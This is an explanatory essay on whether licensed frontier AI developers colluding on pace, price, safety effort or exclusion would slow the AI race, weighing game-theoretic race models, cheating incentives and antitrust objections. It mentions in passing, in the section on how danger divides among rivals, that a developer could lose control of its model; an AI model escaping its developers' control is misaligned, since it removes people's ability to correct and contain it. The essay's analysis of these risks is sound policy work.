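# Whether collusion among licensed frontier AI developers would slow the race and improve safety

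## What could licensed AI developers collude on, and what do the two sides claim?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power, and much of the debate on AI safety concerns whether this competition makes them release systems sooner, and test them less, than they otherwise would. One way to ease the pressure would be to let the companies agree among themselves to limit competition. In most industries, competition law treats such agreements as a wrong done to customers. Some researchers and executives think that in AI they could also be a safety measure. Critics think they would create an ordinary cartel, with safety as an unusually persuasive excuse.

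### A licence that closes the market

Suppose several states adopt common rules for building the most capable AI systems and allow only companies licensed under those rules to build them. Everyone else is an outsider, such as a start-up that cannot afford to comply, a firm in a country that never joined, or a group that releases its model for anyone to download. The conditions favour collusion among licensees, whatever its purpose, because they are few, they know one another, and no newcomer can lawfully undercut them.

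No such international licence exists, though some requests and proposals point towards one. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. SmarterX quotes their one-sentence request, which includes the phrase "an international effort". On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would let a government block a model's training as well as its release, according to a hostile summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

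How many companies would hold a licence depends on where the licensing threshold is set. David Sacks, who chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, counts two, Anthropic and OpenAI, and calls them a duopoly in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. The July signers came from nearly a dozen companies, by SmarterX's rough count, though not all of those need be at the frontier. It is hard to be more exact than "a handful". The number may also shrink without collusion. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the market tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one producer can serve it more cheaply than several, because models are very expensive to train and cheap to run. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, disagree. If Vipra and Korinek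 are right, collusion would mostly speed up concentration that would have happened anyway.

### The terms

Collusion means that rivals restrain competition among themselves. They may agree to do so explicitly, forming a cartel, or each may hold back on the tacit understanding that the others will too. By competing less, they can earn rent, which is profit above what would keep them in the market.

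An externality is a cost or benefit that a decision brings to people who had no part in it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the people inside. The counterpart in frontier AI is the hazard externality, the part of the catastrophe risk from one developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore ignores.

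Racing means developing faster, and with less safety work, than the developers would jointly choose, because each gains from being first. A perfect pact among licensees would make each of them account for the harm its haste does to the other licensees, but not the harm to everyone else. So collusion could end racing completely and still leave development faster than the public would want.

### Four things to agree on

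Anthropic says it has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first long stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic decided this alone, so it was not collusion. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind had promised the same delay on condition that Anthropic kept to its own, the three would have had a pace agreement, which limits how fast developers advance capabilities.

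A price agreement covers what customers pay or how much service the companies sell. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), writes that a developer earns back a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink. Licensees could keep margins high for longer by agreeing not to cut the price of an ageing model when a competitor's newer one appears.

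Agreements among licensed developers could raise or limit safety effort. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) has in mind agreements that raise it through joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources. Licensees might agree, for example, that a rival's team must test each model for at least a month before release, but they could also agree that nobody will test for longer than a month. When OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023, Vipra and Korinek thought it remained to be seen whether the group would lean towards collusion or cooperation.

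Finally, licensees could work together to keep out other developers, for example by lobbying for a ban on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

Antitrust thinking already covers most of these. In a 2026 comment to the US antitrust agencies, the Mercatus Center listed the harms that collaboration among competitors may cause: output restriction, price coordination, exclusion and the suppression of innovation. A pace agreement is meant to slow innovation, so the standard view counts the result that safety advocates want from collusion as a harm.

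Askell and colleagues explain why the standard view might not apply here. Firms in a price war would all be better off if they stopped, but customers mostly benefit when the war continues. Firms that cut safety to gain speed would also be better off if they stopped, but in this case the public would benefit too, as it does when firms stop polluting. Whether the public should want rivals to cooperate therefore depends on what they cooperate on. Rivals can also collude on one thing, such as price, while still competing on another, such as research, which economists call semi-collusion. Askell and colleagues say that a common standard of safety work need not end competition in research and development.

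### The case for collusion

The argument is that restraint would free licensees from the fear of being overtaken, so they would slow down. With less competition, they would earn more and spend some of the extra money on safety. A supervisor would also find it easier to watch a few companies that aren't rushing than many that are.

Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, gave an early account of how such a race begins. In their account, each developer would rather finish first than second, and second than third. If one trims its testing to move faster, its expected rank rises and everyone else's falls, so the others trim theirs too. They finish in roughly the same order as they would have anyway, but with riskier systems. In the worst case, they keep cutting until winning is barely worth anything to the winner.

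They set out the choice as a game between two developers, each of which either cooperates (keeps up an acceptable level of safety work) or defects. Let *a* be a developer's payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it alone defects, and *d* when both defect. If it puts the probability that its rival will cooperate at *p*, it cooperates when

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

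If, for illustration, *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1, each developer does better by defecting whatever its rival does. No amount of trust satisfies the inequality, and both developers end up with 1 when they could have had 3. If a penalty for cheating a faithful partner lowers *c* to 2, cooperation becomes worthwhile once *p* exceeds one half. Developers or governments can try to change each of the five quantities by building trust, raising the gains from cooperating, cutting the loss to a company that cooperates alone, cutting the gain from cheating, or making mutual defection look as bad as it is.

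The paper contains no data on AI companies, and it assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better because they can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes, in which case companies have little reason to race. Ball's account of the few profitable months after a release suggests that the advantage is currently real but short-lived. Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain from speed too, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and the market already make those companies pay for failures. Collusion is thus one remedy among several, and the paper argues for common safety standards but offers no support for a price agreement.

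Vipra and Korinek come closer to the full claim. They write that competition might speed up development so much that society has no time to install guardrails, and that a monopoly held by a responsible developer would then be preferable to "breakneck competition". They report that AI safety researchers think a small number of developers is easier to monitor. They also see a possible benefit in monopolists' tendency to sell less at a higher price, because if each use of a model does some harm to third parties, less use reduces that harm.

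They also make the opposite argument. A few large companies earning monopoly profits would have more money for computing power and talent than many companies with thin margins, and could build more powerful models sooner. The profits that are supposed to pay for safety would instead pay for faster development. Vipra and Korinek recommend a market that newcomers can still enter, with the leading companies regulated like public utilities. Such a market would be more open than one limited to a closed group of licensees.

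The claim that higher profits would make developers safer therefore has rather little support. Askell and colleagues argue that a developer that is sure of coming first has time to be careful, and will be careful to the extent that customers, courts and regulators reward it. It does not follow that a richer developer will be more careful.

### The case against

Critics also assume a closed market, but they expect different results. They argue that protected companies grow careless because dissatisfied customers have nowhere else to go. The companies keep the extra profit from limited competition and spend part of it on influencing the regulator, which comes to share their view of the industry and keeps competitors out. High prices and barriers to entry then give outsiders a strong reason to develop AI where the rules don't apply.

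Some of these points also appear in papers that the other side relies on. Vipra and Korinek note that companies in concentrated markets have less incentive to invest in quality, and that the cost of complying with rules is largely fixed, so it burdens the largest firms least. Askell and colleagues concede in a footnote that a company able to keep out later entrants would probably have weaker market incentives to develop responsibly, though it would still have some.

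Those who make the charge in public disagree about most other things. The venture investor Marc Andreessen has said that Biden administration officials told him AI would be a game of "two or three big companies" working closely with the government, which would shield them from competition. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) quotes his account, which is one man's recollection and, as he admits, partly a paraphrase. *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) discusses what would happen if a handful of developers came to dominate. Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, holds that open models are critical for security, innovation and competition. Their firm invests in the kind of start-up that a licence would shut out, while the most prominent advocates of pacing run or work for the companies that would get one.

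Writing from the left, Cory Doctorow argues in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026) that developers have an economic motive to collude. Customers can switch chatbots at almost no cost, so a developer that has just spent billions on a model loses its buyers as soon as a rival releases a better one, and has to spend again. Doctorow argues that developers can escape this cycle only by agreeing not to compete, but antitrust law forbids such a pact, and Chinese open-weight models, about four months behind the American frontier, would take the business. In his view, talk of superintelligence removes both obstacles because it gives a government grounds to permit the pact and ban the open models. As evidence that technology companies are capable of such collusion, he cites their secret agreement not to poach one another's engineers.

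Doctorow describes the race much as Askell and colleagues do, but he thinks the catastrophic hazard is invented. Without that hazard, nothing would offset the harm that collusion does to customers. But a motive for exaggerating a danger is not evidence about the danger itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that the commercial race is dangerous and still objects to letting the industry police itself.

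Sacks, who was AI czar in the Trump administration, used the word "cartel" in his post of 13 September 2026, but he tells Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models frighten them. He opposes suspending antitrust law for them and replacing product liability with an approval process. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as saying a month earlier that a body which tests and approves models before release would become "pure regulatory capture". Amodei has answered that charge by saying that the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies below set levels of revenue or training spend, according to Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026). Those exemptions protect small firms while they stay small, but they are less help to a firm that wants to reach the frontier.

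Sacks also writes that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is for the two companies "to agree not to build it". That is a pace agreement, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that it is doubtful whether they could lawfully make one without the permission Sacks denies them. If each slows down alone instead, it risks the payoff *b*, which a careful company gets when its rival carries on. Sacks replies that companies already have commercial reasons to be careful, because customers punish unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack would bring enormous liability. This may well be right for ordinary accidents. For catastrophes, Askell and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. No company can pay out more than it owns, so the threat of damages stops growing at that limit, even if the harm is far greater.

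### Where the two chains can break

The two sides disagree about four conditions, and there is evidence on each. First, restraint has to slow the race, but a few well-funded rivals might race as hard as many would. Second, the restraint has to last, although every licensee would gain by cheating while the others held back. Third, some of the money from collusion has to go to safety instead of shareholders, lobbyists or the next training run. Fourth, outside developers must not undo the arrangement, which is a hard condition to meet if they are only four months behind.

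## Does a race slow down when there are fewer rivals, or when rivals act together?

Almost everything known about this question comes from mathematical models, because nobody has data on companies racing towards a technology that might destroy all of them. Researchers specify what each company wants, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no company would gain by changing its own choice alone. In most models, rivals take less risk when they act together, but results vary more on whether having fewer rivals helps.

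### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a model that many later papers start from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *m*, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

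A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins one time in *n*. If one team shaves a little off its safety, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *m*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s·e* to it. The cost is that its AI is now riskier in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance when

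*s* = *m* / (*e·n*)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower *s*. With *m* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams settle at a safety level of one half and five teams at one fifth, so the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If enmity falls to one half, two teams take every precaution and five teams still have a 60% chance of disaster. A larger *m* makes everyone safer, because skimping then does little for a team's place in the race.

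Knowing more about rivals can make disaster more likely. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader only has to worry about the runner-up, and it cuts safety when the runner-up is close. With *m* and *e* again at 1, the probability of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five, compared with 50% and 80% when all teams are ignorant of capabilities.

As an exception to the rule about numbers, more teams can mean less danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *m* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the formulas give a disaster probability of about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team rarely beats four others.

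Armstrong and colleagues concluded that persuading teams to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. They also mention agreements that would move teams away from the Nash equilibrium. Such an agreement does very well in their simplest case, where two ignorant teams with *e* = 1 settle at a safety level of one half. Each team then has a one-in-two chance of winning and a one-in-two chance that its AI works, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both promised full safety, each would expect 0.5, and there would be no disaster even though both teams were still in the race.

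However, the model describes corner-cutting more than speed, because teams trade safety for a better place in the finishing order but the model leaves out how long they take to finish. It also takes the number of teams as given. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) made teams pay for their research and found that only the most competitive would enter a winner-takes-all race. They expected the field to stay small for that reason. If they are right, a licence that caps the number of developers might remove few serious competitors.

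### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety work, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. The likely reason, as in the older model, is that a firm's safety work matters most if that firm wins, and any one firm seldom wins in a crowded field.

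They also find that firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, firms still race even though AGI has negative expected value for them. In an account published by the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

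A made-up example shows why this is rational for each firm. Suppose three identical firms are racing, safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, and there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm would lose 20. For the winner, AGI is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A firm in the race has a one-in-three chance of winning, so it expects 1/3 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −6. A firm that drops out while the other two carry on expects −0.4 × 20 = −8. Each firm therefore does better by racing than by dropping out, although all three would prefer that none of them raced, which would give each firm 0.

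This calculation assumes that the danger stays the same when a firm leaves. If one departure cut the probability of catastrophe from 40% to below 30%, a firm would do better to leave. One departure might lower the risk that much with two or three firms, but is unlikely to with twenty. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the opposite extreme, in which the harm from a shared catastrophe drops out of each player's comparison and players race however large it is. Much of the disagreement about small numbers of firms is therefore about how far one firm's restraint can lower the total risk.

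By the same reasoning, developers who ask for common limits need not be after a cartel's profits. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a firm may want rules for the whole industry because they relieve it of the pressure to give up safety to keep pace with its rivals. But a firm that wanted only the profits could ask for the same rules, so asking for them doesn't show that a developer is sincere.

### How much delay will a developer accept?

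In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how much a month of delay must improve safety before a developer will agree to it. His model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer puts 5% of its computing power into safety research, chooses a constant share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

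Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower developer knows more when it reaches each level of capability, which reduces the danger. But it also spends longer at each level with a dangerous model in use, which adds to the danger. Gan calls the net effect of delay the value of a month, *V*. This is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, the total danger over the whole takeoff period.

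At the speed of his main scenario, extra knowledge subtracts 10.8% and longer exposure adds back 2.6%, so *V* is about 8.3% after rounding. The probability of catastrophe in that scenario is 75%, and one more month would lower it to roughly 73%.

Four quantities determine whether a developer accepts the month:

- *N* is the number of developers, here 3.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, the fraction by which money loses value when it comes a month later, here 0.25%.
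- *k* is the sensitivity of the contest, or how much an early arrival improves a developer's odds of commercial leadership. At *k* = 0.075, a year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.
- *p* is no longer the probability of the previous section. It is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a contest prize, here 0.5. The developers split the other half equally, whoever wins.

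If one of three equal developers delays by a month while the others do not, it loses 0.25% of its expected payoff to discounting. Its chance of the prize also falls by 1.7 percentage points from one in three, which costs it another 2.5%. In general, that second loss is *k*(*N* − 1)*p*/*N*. In return, it gets only a third of *V*, because Gan assumes that each developer creates a third of the industry's hazard. It therefore accepts the month only if

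*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*/*N*

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the racing hurdle:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*

With the values above, this is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month.

A common rule delays every developer by the same month, so nobody's odds change. The hazard falls by the whole of *V* and the only loss is from discounting, so the safety gain needed to justify the delay is *r*, or 0.25% a month. A racing developer would therefore require 33 times as much safety for a month's delay as the three would if they decided together.

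Gan then works out the speeds that follow from these hurdles.

| Who decides | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing developers | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
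| Three under a common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Fewer rivals slow the race in this scenario, but a common rule slows it much more. The hurdle is 5.0% a month with two developers and 10.6% with four, who put everything except the required 5% for safety into research. Going from three developers to two delays arrival by about ten months and raises safety by 22 percentage points. Binding all three to a common rule delays it by 51 months and raises safety by 69 points. Even a rule that could delay arrival by no more than a year is slightly safer than removing a competitor.

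### The contest and the hazard externality

The racing hurdle differs from the common one for two reasons. Each developer wants the prize for itself, and each ignores the hazard that its speed creates for the others. If the first reason matters more, making winning less valuable might slow the race without any limit on speed. If the second matters more, developers would have to agree on a pace.

Gan removes them one at a time. If arriving early no longer improves anyone's odds of winning, three developers cut research to 0.33% of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. By this measure, ending the contest achieves 91% of the risk reduction that a common rule would (63 of 69 percentage points).

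The contest's share of the gap depends on which cause is removed first, though. If each developer first has to count all the hazard its own research creates, while the contest continues, the probability of catastrophe falls to 33%. The contest then accounts for only the remaining drop from 33% to 6%, or 39% of the gap. Its average share over both orders is 65%. The results differ so much because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that bears only a third of the hazard will accept three times as much of it as one that bears it all, in return for any private advantage, including a better chance of the prize.

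When the race is less dangerous, the contest no longer explains most of the gap on average. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe in the race. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the common one, and a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8%. The contest now explains 69% of the gap if it is counted first, 20% if it is counted second, and 44% on average. The case for targeting the prize instead of the pace is therefore strongest if one already believes that catastrophe is likely.

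### The pace a cartel would choose

Gan's common rule sets the speed that maximises the developers' joint profit, so a cartel that coordinated perfectly on pace would also choose the 69 months. Nobody in his model acts for the public. The companies slow almost to a stop because the probability of ruin is high, at three quarters, and a catastrophe would wipe out their own fortunes.

Gan says explicitly that this is not the best outcome for society. The cartel may move too fast because, like any pact among licensees, it ignores the harm to everyone else. But it may also move too slowly, because it ignores what customers lose while they wait for better models.

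The cartel accepts a month's delay if it cuts the hazard by at least 0.25%, because the developers lose 0.25% as much from a month's delay as they would from a catastrophe. The public would want a slower pace than the cartel's if customers lose less from a month's delay than 0.25% of what everyone outside the industry would lose in a catastrophe, and a faster pace if customers lose more than that. If the catastrophe would kill most people, it seems much more likely that the public would want the slower pace, unless delay itself would cause a great many deaths. For a disaster that society could repair within a few years, the cartel might well be too slow.

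Developers have so far promised much less than this. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to internal controls and outside audits. The accord does not cover how fast they may develop. Gan concludes that in his model the race would go on, because each developer would still gain as much from speeding up.

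### How far to trust the numbers

The scenario's inputs are judgements. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research, then chose *k* so that the model produced that share. The table's row for three racing developers therefore restates his assumption, and only the other rows are results of the model.

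At the assumed speed a month is worth 8.3%. Discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75%, and Gan assigns the rest to the commercial prize. Developers may have other reasons to want to be first, such as distrust of a particular rival or the belief that they alone will be careful. *k* would include any such motive. A deal to share the prize would not remove these motives, although a binding limit on pace would still restrain developers who had them.

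The model also fixes safety effort, so it cannot show whether developers would put more effort into safety if they were less hurried. If they could choose, they would move the computing power they use to serve customers into safety, because serving customers earns them nothing in the model.

Gan also reports that the calibration fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of *k* then makes developers settle at half their computing power. The same total danger falls into fewer months, so each month is more dangerous and developers have more reason to hurry. This mostly means that the model can't reproduce the assumed speed. When he keeps *k* at 0.075 and shortens the takeoff to 9 months, the developers race as hard as they can, but a common rule would still stretch the period to 63 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 77% to 10%.

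Weak safety research is a more serious problem for the case for delay. If developers learned nothing about safety in the extra months, *V* would be negative at every speed. Delay would only prolong the exposure, and even a perfect cartel would not slow down. If safety research is three quarters as productive as Gan assumes, a common rule still works well, but at half the productivity he finds no equilibrium in which all the racing developers choose the same speed. Everything in the table depends on developers gaining safety knowledge at a good rate over time, and nobody has measured that rate.

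The result also changes if catastrophe is unlikely. Below a probability of about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality push developers past the assumed speed even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%, though he argues that the figure for an unrestrained takeoff should be higher. At 10%, a month of delay at racing speed is worth 0.63%, which is too little for a racing developer but more than the 0.25% a cartel would require.

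The effect of the number of rivals depends most on how danger is assumed to be divided among them. In the main scenario, the total hazard is fixed, so adding a developer makes each one responsible for a smaller share. Gan also tries a scenario in which each developer adds a fixed amount of hazard. His formula then gives hurdles of 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so each developer races about as hard whether it has one rival or four. Total risk still rises with the number of developers in the cases he calculates, because each one adds its own hazard.

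The alternative seems closer to Gan's concern that a developer could lose control of its model. A second company's model would add another chance of this happening. If so, a smaller field helps mainly because there are fewer dangerous projects, and the remaining developers would feel only slightly less pressure.

### Slowing down without a deal

Developers in Gan's model choose a speed once and keep it. Real developers watch each other and react, which could let them slow down together without a formal agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can react to each other in this way. Each advances until it decides to stop for good, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. In the model, only developing the technology is dangerous, so once both firms have stopped, they can safely profit from what they have built.

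Each firm eventually reaches a point where it would stop if its rival's technology stood still, because the extra profit from continuing no longer justifies the risk. If one firm stops there, its rival sees this and, as the only firm still advancing, prefers to stop too. Because each firm can foresee this, both stop at that point without a cartel. They stop no earlier than a monopolist would, and in several of Fudenberg and Koh's examples the two stopping points are close together. This result requires each firm to see immediately when the other stops. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops.

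In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the same two economists let firms pause and start again. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and the hazard begins when the leading firm gets ahead of it. When the hazard is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms hold back because each fears for its own profits. In between, both racing and holding back are equilibria, and the firms may get stuck in the worse one.

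Two evenly matched firms would both rather pace than race if the hazard from racing exceeds the growth they give up by slowing to the speed of safety. Suppose that their profits grow by 4% a year when both develop at full speed, and that safety advances at half that speed. Pacing would halve their growth, so both would prefer it once racing carries a hazard of more than 2% a year. This holds even if neither firm cares about the rest of humanity.

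An agreement would help most when the hazard is in the middle range. There, two firms will both race if each expects the other to, and a credible conversation could change those expectations. At low hazard, an agreement would need real enforcement because each firm would rather keep racing. At high hazard, it would add little. The developers in Gan's model keep racing at a 75% risk of catastrophe partly because none of them can slow down and wait to see whether the others follow.

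The ability to react also explains why researchers disagree about whether it is safer for firms to know each other's progress. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing a rival's capability is dangerous because a leader that sees someone close behind cuts its safety, and the game ends before the rival can respond. In the later game, pacing is harder when a firm's internal progress takes longer to become visible, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Disclosure among licensees is therefore useful if they can respond to one another's moves, but risky if they use it only to judge how hard to race.

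### Merging is different from coordinating

A merger removes a competitor, while a pace agreement keeps every competitor but limits how fast they move. The two have the same effect only when mergers leave a single developer. Gan's racing hurdle then falls to *r*, because one owner bears all the hazard to the industry and has nobody to beat. If a merger reduces three developers to two, the remaining two still demand 5.0% a month, twenty times the common hurdle.

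That comparison probably overstates the benefits of mergers. When Gan's model goes from three developers to two, the third developer's computing power disappears, but in a real merger the buyer would keep the chips. Under Gan's assumptions, a merged company that ran one project on twice the computing power would do research about 40% faster for the same share of effort. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors instead hold the industry's total resources constant, so each firm has more when there are fewer firms. Consolidation improves welfare in some of their cases, but more resources per firm always make the expected arrival earlier.

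Who merges also matters. When the teams in Armstrong's model know one another's capabilities, how much care the leader takes depends on how far it is ahead of the runner-up. If the leader buys the runner-up, the nearest remaining rival is further behind and the leader can take more care. If two laggards merge and catch up as a result, the leader takes more risk than before, even though there are fewer teams.

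Even a monopoly is not necessarily slower than a pact. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits by 6% a year and a rival's progress lowers them by 4%. Under Fudenberg and Koh's rule for stopping, a firm with no active rival continues until the hazard reaches 6% a year, because it keeps the whole gain. Two firms that advance in step each gain only 2% a year (6% minus 4%), so under a pact they would stop when the hazard reaches 2%.

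One clear advantage of a merged company is that it has no partners to distrust. Under Gan's common rule, three companies hold back when a month of delay is worth 0.25%, but each company deciding for itself would hold back only if it were worth 8.3%.

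## Would colluding developers keep to the slower pace?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote both men at the start of *Racing to Ruin*.

By Gan's figures, a developer would gain by cheating unless the others could notice and respond. If three developers follow his common rule and one secretly brings its own arrival forward by a month, earlier profits and a better chance of the contest prize raise its expected payoff by about 2.75%. The extra danger from its haste lowers that payoff by only about 0.08%.

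### What cheating gains and costs

Economists usually study this problem as a repeated game, in which the same firms meet period after period. Let *C* be what a member earns per period while everyone complies, *D* what it earns while it cheats unnoticed, and *P* what it earns once the others have found out and the agreement has broken down. The discount factor *d* is what a dollar due next period is worth today. If the others need *k* periods to notice, a cheat earns *D* for *k* periods and *P* ever after, which is worth

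[*D*(1 − *d*^*k*) + *P·d*^*k*] / (1 − *d*)

Complying for ever is worth *C* / (1 − *d*). Complying is at least as good when

*d*^*k* ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *P*)

With *C* = 10, *D* = 16 and *P* = 6, the right-hand side is 0.6. If the others notice the cheating after one period, the agreement holds for any *d* of at least 0.6. If they take three periods, *d* must be at least 0.84, because the cheating developer earns the high profit for longer and is punished later.

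Collusion is easier to sustain with few members. *What Determines Cartel Success* (Levenstein and Suslow 2006), a survey of research on cartels, sets out the textbook case of a price cartel whose members share the monopoly profit equally. A member that undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period, and after that nobody makes a profit. The condition then becomes *d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n* for *n* firms, or 0.5 for two firms and 0.8 for five. In a larger cartel, each member has a smaller share to lose, while the profit from undercutting stays the same.

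Ordinary interest rates hardly affect whether developers would keep to an agreement. At Gan's discount rate of 0.25% a month, the agreement in the example would survive cheating that stayed hidden for 17 years. But if there were also a 5% chance each month that something unrelated, such as a new technology from elsewhere, would end the members' profits for good, the agreement would survive only if the others discovered the cheating within about nine months. A developer that doubts whether today's market will exist in two years has little reason to protect its share of that market by keeping to the agreement.

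### When the lead outlasts the punishment

In a price cartel, the cheat's advantage disappears as soon as the others cut their prices too. But a developer that has secretly moved ahead keeps what it has learned, and its models may help it stay ahead, so *P* could be higher than *C*. If *P* is 11 instead of 6, the right-hand side of the condition rises to 1.2. No discount factor is high enough to meet that condition, because the developer does better under the punishment than by complying.

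The danger of the technology, by contrast, discourages cheating, because a catastrophe would ruin the cheat as well. If racing ahead alone carries an expected loss of 4 per period, *D* falls from 16 to 12. With *P* back at 6, the agreement holds at *d* = 0.33 when detection takes one period and at 0.69 when it takes three. If the expected loss is more than 6, cheating is worse than complying from the start, and the members need no punishment.

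Retaliation is also riskier than in an ordinary cartel. Price-fixers who punish a cheat with a price war lose some profit. The obvious way for AI developers to punish a cheat is to start racing too, which exposes them to the catastrophe they were trying to avoid. A developer considering cheating may therefore doubt that the others would retaliate.

### When two firms can hold each other back

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes all of these forces in a game where two firms develop above or below a steadily rising safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh use three quantities to work out when restraint can last. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* when it develops at full speed and shrink at a rate *β* when its rival does. The safety threshold rises at a fraction *g* of full speed. In the simplest version, the hazard jumps to a fixed yearly rate as soon as the leading firm passes the threshold.

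Two cutoffs then divide the possible hazards into three ranges:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is the growth that each firm gives up when both pace, only racing can last.
- Between that level and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last and permanent racing cannot. A firm in the lead would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never slowed, because the danger it avoids outweighs all the growth it gives up.

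If *α* is 10% a year, *β* is 6%, and *g* is one half, the cutoffs are 2% and 5%. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, they would fall to 1% and 2.5%. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth.

In the middle range, two firms that see each other's progress immediately can sustain the slower pace with a simple rule. Both keep to it until either one races, and then both race forever. The threat is credible in this range because racing is the best response to a rival that races. With immediate detection, *k* is zero and the earlier condition reduces to *C* ≥ *P*, so the agreement holds if its members prefer it to a breakdown. Fudenberg and Koh prove the equivalent result for their game.

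Keeping to the slower pace is harder when one firm is ahead, because the leader has to give up its lead. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower develops at full speed until it catches up. The leader may race a little further at first, but then it waits, and once the two are level they both advance only as fast as safety does. The leader will wait only if it expects the follower to slow down after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that waits for a rival that never slows down ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start.

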